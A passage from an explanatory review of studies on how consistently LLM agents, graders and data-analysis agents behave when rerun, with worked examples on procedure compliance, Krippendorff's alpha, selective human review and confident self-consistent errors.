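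Neither measure reflects the fault in run B. Runs A and B both refund the right amount, so pass^2 is 100% and outcome consistency is 1. A tester who cares about method can redefine success to require every prescribed call. Run B then fails, and both scores drop to 0.

### Stable tools, varying arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured edit similarity and argument overlap on 19 office tasks, such as finding Alice's address and emailing her that a meeting has moved. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, did each task ten times at temperature 1, making 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models.

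The order of tools was more stable than the arguments, with an average similarity of 0.87 between tool sequences and an average argument overlap of 0.69. Part of that gap comes from the method. Yagubyan paired calls by position and scored a pair as 0 if the tools differed, so an extra call early in a run lowers the argument score for every later step, as in runs A and B.

Yagubyan then scored each run. A run passed if it called all the necessary tools, used the right values for key arguments and ended with a reply that contained the expected content. For one task, the tools also had to be called in a fixed order. This score is much closer to a test of compliance than a check of the final answer would be. The pass rate was 90.2% where the tool sequences were stable, with a similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2% where they were less stable.

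Some of this difference is built in, because if an agent leaves out a necessary tool in four of ten runs, its sequences become less similar and those four runs also fail. This is useful for checking procedures, since unstable sequences can point to missing steps. But the prompts asked only for a result and told the agents to use the tools as needed, so the score reflects Yagubyan's idea of a minimal solution, not a method the agents had to follow. The comparison also doesn't adjust for difficulty, so the less stable group may contain more hard tasks.

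Variation in arguments barely predicted failure, with a correlation of 0.12 that could easily be due to chance. Many of the differences were harmless, such as searching for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. But the scoring checked only a few key arguments, so this result doesn't extend to procedures that fix more of them. For example, if the procedure fixes the refund amount and the shop's agent refunds €72 in one run and €80 in another, it broke the procedure in at least one run.

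Ambiguous requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call" lowered argument overlap from 0.72 to 0.52 and sequence similarity from 0.89 to 0.79. The wording of the task affected argument overlap more than the choice of model did.

About 60% of first divergences came in the first two calls. Yagubyan suggests monitoring only those two, but the tasks were short, averaging 1.9 calls for easy tasks and 3.0 for hard ones. In a 40-step procedure, most opportunities to deviate come after the second call.

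### Consistent routes and correct answers

The largest of these experiments measured only correctness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave 200 HotpotQA questions to agents built on four models and ran each question ten times, for 8,000 runs. The agents could search for article titles, retrieve an article or give a final answer. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each agent used for each question.

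When an agent used at most two sequences of steps, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy, 1–2 sequences | Accuracy, 4 or more | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

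The AUROC column gives the best result among several measures of consistency. For three of the models, the best measure was the entropy of the final answers. The number of action sequences worked best only for Gemini. Agreement between runs on the second action barely predicted wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60. Comparing trajectories is therefore not necessarily better than comparing answers for finding errors, but it can show which steps the agent took.

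Mehta also evaluated both an agent's agreement and its stated confidence on 100 of the questions. Across the three models, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Del and colleagues found stated confidence far more useful for reasoning models that answered without tools, so which signal is better seems to depend on the setting.

### Filtering instead of voting

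A user who runs the same question three times can take a vote, or can accept the answer only if all three runs agree and otherwise leave the question unanswered or pass it to a person. In Mehta's experiment, voting hardly helped, while this filtering raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models.

| Model | One run | Vote of three | Only when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
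|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 65% |

Voting had helped PaLM much more on math problems. Mehta attributes the small gains here to systematic errors, in which an early wrong action, such as a poor first search, commits the agent to a wrong path, and other runs often make the same mistake. A filter needs only enough disagreement to flag the question, not a correct majority.

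The filter also rejects many good answers. The figures imply that on the questions it left unanswered, a single run would have been right about 58% of the time for Llama, 69% for GPT-5 and 71% for Claude. Filtering therefore makes sense when a wrong answer is much worse than having to check the question again.

Gemini's results suggest that comparing steps can catch errors that comparing answers misses. Requiring three matching answers raised its accuracy by only about one point over a single run. Accuracy was 86.5%, 14 points above a single run, on the 122 questions where it used at most two action sequences over ten runs. These were 61% of all questions, similar to the share with three matching answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, since it uses ten runs instead of three, but it suggests that Gemini often reached the same wrong answer by different routes, which a check of answers alone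 would have missed.

### Difficulty explains much of the link

Hard questions may cause both inconsistent routes and wrong answers, in which case consistency would predict accuracy even if neither affected the other. To check, Mehta sorted the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. The accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent routes was smaller among the 132 easy questions than over all questions. It fell from 45 points to 17 for Gemini, from 18 to 11 for Llama and from 33 to 7 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude.

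A second analysis, which treated difficulty as a continuous scale, gave similar results. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Claude answered over 90% of the easy questions correctly whether or not its steps varied, which left little variation in accuracy to predict. The adjustment may also remove slightly too much of the correlation, because the measure of difficulty includes the accuracy of the model being studied.

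An agent may take different steps when a task is rerun only because the task is hard. This matters more to someone checking whether the agent followed a procedure. A user who only wants to know which answers to distrust can ignore the problem, because knowing which questions are hard is still useful.

On the 36 hardest questions, models that took a consistent route were wrong more often than right. A model took a consistent route on one of these questions in 61 cases, and its most common answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 answers were actually correct but written differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Even counting those as right, the models were right in only about 40% of the 61 cases.

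### Stable behavior without correct answers

In a related experiment, Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a Llama 3.1 70B agent ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions. They compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent what it is processing, at the fourth step to find out whether an agent that settles on one interpretation early then behaves in a stable way.

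Across all questions, runs with more similar hidden states varied less in their number of steps, with a correlation of −0.35. The correlation was −0.57 on easy questions and −0.02 on hard ones. Similarity between the documents the agent had read explained most of this link. It predicted stable behavior better than hidden-state similarity did, and adding hidden-state similarity to document similarity barely improved the prediction.

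These correlations concern only stability. To look at accuracy, Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually got right with 21 on which it kept giving the same answer and was nearly always marked wrong. The hidden states were about equally similar in both groups (0.90 and 0.93 out of 1), so their similarity did little to show whether the model had settled on a right answer. However, the relative variation in the number of steps was about twice as large in the wrong group.

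The scoring makes even this result uncertain. The agent's accuracy was about 70% under the strict rule used for these groups, but elsewhere in the work, a looser rule gave the standard agent 92% on 100 HotpotQA questions. If the questions were the same, many of the "confidently wrong" answers were probably correct but in an unexpected form, which could explain why the two groups looked alike.

An experiment with the prompt gives clearer evidence that an agent can become more stable without becoming more accurate. At the third step, Mehta and Datta told the agent to commit to a strategy before going on. Its step counts then varied 28% less than when they inserted neutral text of the same length, but its accuracy did not change significantly. Step counts varied 15% less than with no inserted text, a difference that could be due to chance.

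### Why the results differ

What a stable trajectory indicates depends on how often the agent succeeds, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between the studies. Over all 200 questions in Mehta's larger experiment, Claude took a consistent route to a right answer on 67.5% and to a wrong one on 10%, so its consistent routes led to right answers about 87% of the time. On the hardest questions, where all four models usually failed, consistent routes mostly led to wrong answers.

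Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) found the same reversal in the signal in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. They tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, comparing one run at temperature 0 with three more at 0.7. On one set, gpt-oss-20b succeeded on only 5% of tasks, and edit similarity had an AUROC of 0.29 for predicting success, so successful tasks tended to have less consistent runs than failed ones. The exact figure is unreliable because there were only ten successes, but the direction makes sense for an agent that nearly always fails.

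In most settings, at least one way of comparing trajectories was useful, with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.77 on the same set of tasks for the other four models. No measure was best in every setting, but set overlap was often among the best. Comparing only the first action performed close to chance on the customer-service tasks, because nearly every run began with a message to the customer.

The studies also measured different things and called them consistency. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), Mehta had four models try to repair 50 software bugs, with five runs per bug. Runs with similar step counts did not necessarily use similar commands (the correlation was only 0.14) or produce similar repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the steadiest step counts and fixed the most bugs, but its repairs resembled each other least. For 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a repair in all five runs, but none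 passed the tests.

The same reasoning applies to compliance. Stable trajectories mostly mean that the agent did what it usually does, whether that is following the procedure or skipping a step. A tester can find out which by comparing a few of the stable trajectories with the written procedure.

### Consistency across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, using files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent did every task five times. They set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it, so sampling caused little of the variation in those models.

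Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Many agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as the tasks got harder, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

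The agents also scored much higher on the frequency of their actions than on their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary in when they take them. The two scales aren't directly comparable, though, so some of the reported gap may come from the formulas. Runs A and B of the refund task score 0.89 for frequency and 0.80 for order, although the only difference is one missing step and the remaining steps are in the same order.

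Some of the variation came from outside the agents. GAIA runs used the live web, and in τ-bench a language model played the customer.

### When different routes are legitimate

Many procedures don't specify the order of every step. Rabanser and colleagues describe a coding agent adding input checks to a login form. It might start with the page the user sees, the server or the tests, and all three orders can be correct. They recommend leaving trajectory consistency out of an agent's overall score when such flexibility is useful.

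In the refund procedure, the agent might be free to calculate the amount before or after reading the policy if the order record already states the refund rate. It must still do both before issuing the refund. The table compares run A with four other runs.

| Run | What happened | Edit similarity | Set overlap | Frequency consistency | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Never read the policy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | No |
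| C | Calculated the amount, then read the policy | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| D | Issued the refund, then read the policy | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | No |
| E | Issued the refund twice | 0.83 | 1 | 0.98 | No |

None of the three measures accounts for which differences the procedure allows. Each gives runs C and D the same score, although only C is acceptable. Run E, which cost the shop an extra €72, has the highest edit similarity of the four.

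The remedy is to write down the order that matters as a set of dependencies. Researchers often draw these as a graph, with an arrow from each step to any step that has to wait for it. The refund procedure has five arrows: from the order lookup to the policy and to the calculation, from each of those to the refund, and from the refund to the email. A run complies if it includes every required call, makes the calls in an order the arrows allow, and doesn't repeat a step that should happen once. Run C passes. Run B fails because it lacks a required call, run D because it issues the refund before the policy step, and run E because it repeats the refund.

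The tester should decide in advance how to treat harmless differences between runs. An agent may repeat a lookup after a network error. This changes nothing, so the check can ignore it, but repeating a payment or an email is a departure from the procedure. An agent may also use a search tool to find a contact when a direct lookup would do. If two tools do the same job, the tester can give them the same name before comparing runs.

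With rules this precise, software can check each run directly, so the tester doesn't have to infer a skipped step from disagreement between runs. The tester can then use reruns to measure how often the agent departs from the procedure. If run B's omission occurs in one run out of ten, the tester has a 10% chance of seeing it in a single run and about a 65% chance of seeing it at least once in ten independent runs.

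Comparing runs is more useful when the procedure exists only as prose, or when nobody has worked out which steps depend on each other. The tester can group the runs by the sequence of tools the agent used and read one run from each group. If ten runs follow three routes, the tester reads three logs instead of ten, then decides whether the procedure allows each route.

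## Rerunning graders and data analysts that were given a protocol

Software can check whether an agent looked up an order before refunding it, but it can't easily check whether a grader deducted the right number of points for weak organization or a data analyst handled missing records sensibly. People give models written protocols for both grading and data analysis, usually without an answer key. Parts of a protocol may be precise enough to count as a procedure, while others leave room for judgment, so two different scores for one essay don't prove that either is wrong. Most of the experiments below measure repeatability or agreement with people, not whether the model followed the protocol.

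### Measuring a grader's agreement with itself

Suppose a model scores the organization of five essays from 1 to 4 and does so three times. The scores are made up.

| Essay | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only two of the five essays get the same score in every run, but no essay's scores differ by more than a point. *Krippendorff's alpha* summarizes such a table and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

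α = 1 − D(o)/D(e)

D(o), the observed disagreement, is the average distance between two scores for the same essay. D(e), the expected disagreement, is the average distance between any two scores in the table, whichever essays they belong to. Alpha is 1 if the runs always agree and about 0 if two scores for the same essay are no closer than two scores picked at random. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as good agreement.

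The tester has to choose the distance, and the choice can affect whether a grader looks reliable. For labels such as "pass" and "fail", every mismatch counts as 1. Applied to the scores in the table, this rule counts near misses as full disagreements. Scores differ in 6 of the 15 same-essay pairs and 81 of all 105 pairs, so alpha is 1 − (6/15)/(81/105) = 0.48. For numerical scores, the tester can square the difference, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. D(o) is still 0.4, because every same-essay mismatch is a single point, but D(e) rises to 236/105, or 2.25, and alpha rises to 0.82.

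The correction for chance matters most when nearly every item gets the same score. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each choose the first of two labels 95% of the time. Even if they ignore the texts, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. An observed agreement of 90% would therefore give an alpha slightly below 0.

### How repeatable model graders are

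Haldar and Hockenmaier used three open models as judges and ran each three times on the same items with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. In the SummaC task, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article. In MT-Bench, it reads two chatbots' conversations with a user and picks the better one or declares a tie. The accuracy columns show how well the SummaC verdicts matched human labels.

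| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

No judge reached 0.8 on either task. Qwen3-32B was the most consistent, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. A judge picking one of the three verdicts at random would do so in 11%, so Qwen3-32B was clearly responding to the conversations.

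Switching off sampling makes the verdicts repeatable, but accuracy was slightly lower than for an average sampled run. Voting over three runs raised accuracy by one to three points. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found about the same alpha, so the instability didn't go away with more runs.

Results on a third task, SummEval, suggest that the rubric is part of the problem. The judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with one call per criterion. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 agreed with themselves well on coherence and factual consistency but very poorly on fluency. The fluency instructions were to read the summary, identify language issues that affect readability, and give a score. They didn't specify how many issues, or how serious, separate a 3 from a 4, so a judge could follow them fully and still give different scores. If most of the summaries were fluent, that may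 also explain some of the low agreement, because alpha drops when most items deserve nearly the same score.

### Repeatable scores that people disagree with

Other judges give nearly identical scores when rerun. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured repeatability and agreement with people separately. GPT-2, a small, very old model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Two models small enough to run on a personal computer then scored each answer three times, using a rubric for correctness, relevance, clarity and other qualities.

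| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA, the more repeatable judge, was also less accurate. On mathematics questions, its scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the human scores. Disagreement among the people can't explain this, because the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.97. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with the human scores, so a second model would have been a poor substitute for human scores.

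These repeat rates aren't corrected for chance, so they aren't directly comparable with the alphas in *Rating Roulette*. Tiwari also doesn't state the judges' temperature, which affects how often scores repeat.

A much larger experiment separates variation between runs from errors that repeat. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score each of 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times at temperature 0.7. The rubric has five criteria worth up to 200 points each. Differences between runs accounted for only 7.8% of the variance in total scores, while differences in how harshly each model scored on average accounted for 16.7%. Most of the rest came from differences between the essays.

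The standard deviation of scores between runs was about 43 points on the 1,000-point scale. Averaging three runs reduces that to 25. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays an average of 189 points lower than people did, and averaging more runs doesn't change that. Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points higher. All 12 models still had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation.

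Measuring each model's average offset from human scores on 100 essays and subtracting it reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from disagreements about individual essays. Sunkavalli also found that the temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model.

### Sending uncertain scores to people

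Even though repeated scores can be wrong, scattered ones are a useful signal of which answers to check. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested this at the University of Amsterdam. They call the method SURE, for selective uncertainty-based re-evaluation. It works as follows:

1. A model scores each student answer 20 times.
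2. The most common score becomes the provisional score, and its share of the 20 runs is the certainty. This is the agreement rate under another name.
3. If the certainty is below 0.7, so that fewer than 14 runs agree, a person scores the answer instead.

The data were 46 students' answers to 130 programming exercises and open questions in five assignments. Each rubric listed deductions, such as half a point for not setting the working directory correctly. Four people graded the answers independently, and their most common score served as the standard. The researchers then simulated the review by replacing each flagged score with one from a randomly chosen human grader, so that grader's mistakes also counted.

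Korthals and colleagues used the first assignment to tune the method. Correct scores mostly had a certainty of 100%, while incorrect ones were spread over lower values. Compared with voting alone, human review multiplied the odds of a correct score by about 3.7 for gpt-4.1-nano, the weakest of the three models, and by 1.9 for gpt-oss-20b, the strongest. After review, gpt-oss-20b and a combination of all three models were about as accurate as the human graders, while the other two models were still less accurate. They also tried more elaborate measures of spread, but these predicted errors no better than the agreement rate did.

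Small errors add up when a grade combines dozens of answers. When gpt-4.1-nano graded each answer once, 7% of students' assignment grades fell within the human graders' range, and the furthest was 1.9 points outside it on a 10-point scale. With SURE, 61% fell within the range, and the furthest was 0.4 points outside it.

Korthals and colleagues report that on the other four assignments, with the threshold fixed at 0.7, human review again made the scores more accurate and took 40% to 90% less time than grading everything by hand. With the three models combined, 70% to 90% of grades fell within the human range. The models scored too low on average, and voting over 20 runs reduced this bias but didn't remove it. A later test with GPT-5 suggested that human review might be unnecessary with large reasoning models, at least for this kind of grading.

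A protocol can cause errors even if the model follows it. One of the rubrics required graders to deduct a point if a student "doesn't explicitly mention division by zero". In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o often deducted the point from students who had written that you cannot divide by 0. This arguably followed the rubric to the letter, but 45% of the scores for that question were wrong. After the researchers changed the rubric to accept any explanation of the idea, 14% were wrong. The second experiment also used different models, so the new wording may not explain the whole improvement.

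### Ten analyses of the same data

A data analysis offers many more points at which runs can diverge. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a task that a manager might give to a junior analyst. The data were 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write code for five steps:

1. Combine the files.
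2. Find reappointments by matching names, positions and organizations.
3. Calculate each organization's reappointment rate for each year.
4. Fit a regression, a line that relates the rate to the number of appointments.
5. Plot the result.

The prompt gave the steps either all at once or one at a time. With the six models and four temperatures, this made 48 configurations, and Cui and Alexander ran each one ten times. They compared the outputs with each other and with a person's analysis.

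Runs with identical settings gave different results, even at temperature 0. The files nearly always had the right columns and data types, so a format check would have missed the differences. Matches with the human analysis were rarest in steps 2 and 3 and more common in the regression. The instructions for preparing the data didn't specify how to sort the records, how to break ties, or what to do when an organization's name was missing. Those choices determined which appointments counted as reappointments and which rows entered the regression.

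The regression estimates formed clusters, as they would if groups of runs had made the same choices. Most runs found no statistically significant relationship, but the slope was positive in some and negative in others. A few runs produced results that an analyst could have reported as significant. Cui and Alexander don't treat every departure from the human analysis as an error, since another competent person might also have prepared the data differently.

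When Gemini Flash 3 got the steps one at a time, every run stopped at step 2 because the code looked for a file in the wrong place. A tester who recorded only whether each run finished would have seen perfect agreement among the runs.

### Choices that the protocol leaves open

Teams of human researchers also reach different conclusions from the same data. In a 2018 project, 29 teams analyzed whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and 2.93 means almost three times the odds of a red card. The teams had made different but reasonable decisions about, for example, which other variables to adjust for.

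Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of project with AI agents. They used the soccer data, an experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, but decided for itself how to clean the data and which statistical model to fit. Four language models produced 4,946 analyses at temperature 1.

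This experiment comes closer than the others to checking method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the full log of each run and rejected those with invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or other serious faults. It accepted 3,303 runs, or 67%. The accepted runs still disagreed, so bad runs didn't cause all the spread. On the voter data, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The check isn't independent of the models, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts.

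The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was probably false, and others were told to search for the analysis that most strongly supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The audit rejected many runs in the second group, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Runs can therefore agree only because their prompt favors one conclusion.

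To find out how much a more detailed plan would help, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original one, and the choices the team hadn't documented didn't change the conclusion. One would expect this if the earlier spread came mainly from decisions the prompt had left open. Some of the agreement could also come from recall, since the soccer project is famous and its results were probably in the models' training data.

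### Finding the decision that carries the spread

A total score or a final estimate doesn't show which part of a protocol causes the variation. To find out, a tester can split the protocol into single decisions and rerun each one separately:

1. List the decisions that the protocol requires, such as one score per criterion or one rule for missing values.
2. Put each decision in its own call, and give every run the same inputs.
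3. Run each decision about ten times and calculate the spread.
4. Rewrite or investigate the decision with the largest effect on the result.

Suppose a model grades a student's lab report on five criteria, each worth 0 to 4 points. The variance is the average squared distance of the ten scores from their mean.

| Criterion | Scores in ten runs | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a testable hypothesis | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0% |
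| Lists the materials | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.09 | 4% |
| Gives units | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Names sources of error | 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Shows scientific insight | 1, 4, 2, 0, 3, 4, 1, 3, 0, 2 | 2.00 | 89% |
| **Total** | | **2.25** | **100%** |

The calls are independent, so the variances add. The total score has a standard deviation of √2.25, or 1.5 points out of 20, and "shows scientific insight" accounts for nearly all of that spread. If that criterion were as stable as the first, the standard deviation would be 0.5.

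The result doesn't yet show whether the model guessed or the criterion was too vague. To find out, the tester can clarify the criterion and rerun the grading, as with the rounding rule in the fee example. The new criterion might award one point each for comparing the result with the hypothesis, explaining an unexpected value, proposing a follow-up experiment and stating a limit of the method. If the scores still range from 0 to 4, the model probably isn't applying the criterion, since a person could check the report for each of the four items.

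Separate calls matter because scores from a single call can influence each other. Researchers who study human graders call this the *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression raises the scores on every criterion. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each criterion in its own call, the median of a halo measure fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Because of this effect, a model may score a criterion differently on its own than as part of the full rubric, so the tester should also run the full rubric ten times. If the variance of those ten totals is well above 2.25, the scores on different criteria probably rise and fall together from run to run.

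Grading each criterion separately helps the tester find a faulty one but may not produce better grades. The research organization RAND found it consistently less accurate than using a single rubric. Once the tester has repaired the faulty criterion, it may be best to go back to scoring the whole rubric in one call.

For a data analysis, the tester has to keep differences in early steps from affecting later ones. With the New Brunswick data, ten runs would start from the same combined file and only identify the reappointments. Another ten would start from one agreed list of reappointments and only calculate the rates. If the runs differ on the first task and agree on the second, the matching rule needs more detail.

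A decision can vary a lot between runs without affecting the conclusion, so the tester should also measure its effect. One way is to rerun the code from a single run with only the rule for missing names changed. If the slope hardly changes, the rule isn't causing the spread in slopes, even if half the runs used one version and half the other.

The list of decisions will probably be incomplete at first. Balaji and colleagues call a choice that appears in an analyst's code but not in the written report, such as dropping rows with missing values, a "silent decision". They also point out that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from the analyses by Bertran and colleagues didn't fit the categories prepared for them. Their own software instead builds the list from the code by grouping the different ways that runs handled the same question. A tester with ten short scripts can do the same by reading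 them side by side.

### Averages that hide guesses

Adding more criteria makes a total look more stable, whether or not the model applies any of them. In the lab report example, the average over the five criteria is 2.7 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Someone who saw only that average would have no reason to suspect that one of the five scores varies from 0 to 4 between runs.

The forum post *Making LLM Graders Consistent* recommends averaging for this reason. Under its method, a model invents a dozen or two criteria, scores each from 1 to 10, and averages the results. The post acknowledges that single scores may still vary, and that the quality of the criteria affects accuracy but has little effect on consistency.

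In the extreme case where a model picks every score from 1 to 10 at random, one score has a standard deviation of 2.9, and the average of 20 scores has a standard deviation of 2.9/√20, or 0.64. That average falls between about 4.2 and 6.8 in 95% of runs, so a poem would get roughly 5.5 every time even though the model had guessed all 20 scores.

The tester could catch this grader by including several poems and calculating Krippendorff's alpha. Good and bad poems would all get about 5.5, so two scores for the same poem would be no closer than scores for different poems, and alpha would be near 0. Alpha can still be high if the model guesses on only a few criteria and applies the others properly, so the tester should calculate it for each criterion before averaging.

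## When every run agrees and the procedure was still not followed

A grader that averages 20 guesses looks consistent because the errors in its guesses cancel out. A model can also depart from a procedure in the same way every time, and then rerunning the task will never reveal the departure. The check needed to detect it depends on why the runs agree.

### False beliefs that survive resampling

Suppose a procedure requires a model to convert nautical miles to kilometers, and the model multiplies by 1.609, the factor for ordinary miles. It carries out every step and gets the same wrong result in every run.

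Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such self-consistent errors on trivia and science questions. Each model answered each question once at temperature 0 and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise.

The researchers then made one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones, and added an equal number of correct answers to each. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state.

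| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model judges its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's own state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent errors. The definition nearly guarantees this, because 16 answers with the same meaning have entropy close to zero, so an error's entropy can at best match that of the correct answers, some of which vary a little.

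More worryingly, among nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but at least as many self-consistent ones. If this holds more widely, reruns will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models grow.

Some of these errors may be less stable than they look. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 90% of runs will give it in all 15 samples about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). If the model is choosing between two single-token answers, 90% at temperature 0.5 corresponds to 75% at temperature 1, where all 15 samples would match only about 1% of the time. It is worth rerunning at temperature 1 before deciding that an error is stable.

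Training can make errors more stable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The base models each gave 38 to 104 of these confident errors, while the tuned versions each gave 560 to 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many as their base versions. Chat formatting explained part of the increase, but three of the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors when given the same plain prompts as their base versions.

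The researchers then sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error. The new samples repeated the same false answer for 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors, which made up 5% to 16% of those models' wrong answers. The researchers tried five remedies that didn't involve retraining, including voting over samples. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

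Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the tuned ones. Tuning doesn't always lower the AUROC this much, since Farquhar and colleagues measured 0.79 on models that were also tuned for chat.

### Confident errors about known facts

A model can also repeat a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then put the same questions in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. The models got some of them wrong, and for 10% to 40% of these errors their certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The result held for three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy.

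Repeating the altered prompt would miss many of these errors, but comparing its answers with those from the plain prompt would expose all of them, because the researchers had selected questions that the model answered correctly in plain form. A tester can similarly put irrelevant text around the same procedure and check whether the result changes. This check can still miss errors, because some confident errors appeared in more than one setting. With Llama on trivia questions, 27% of the questions with a confident error in at least one of two settings had one in both, compared with about 4% for random selections of errors.

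In long answers, one false claim can make later ones look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a series with the false claims that directly followed it. For four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, and there were nearly four times as many of them. A tester should therefore rerun a long task from the beginning. If the reruns start halfway, they will all have any earlier mistake in their input.

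All these experiments measured factual correctness. A tester can often remove factual errors by supplying the fact in the procedure. If the procedure gives the factor 1.852 for converting nautical miles to kilometres, the model doesn't need to remember it, and a run that uses 1.609 has clearly departed from the instructions.

### Hard tasks and varied errors

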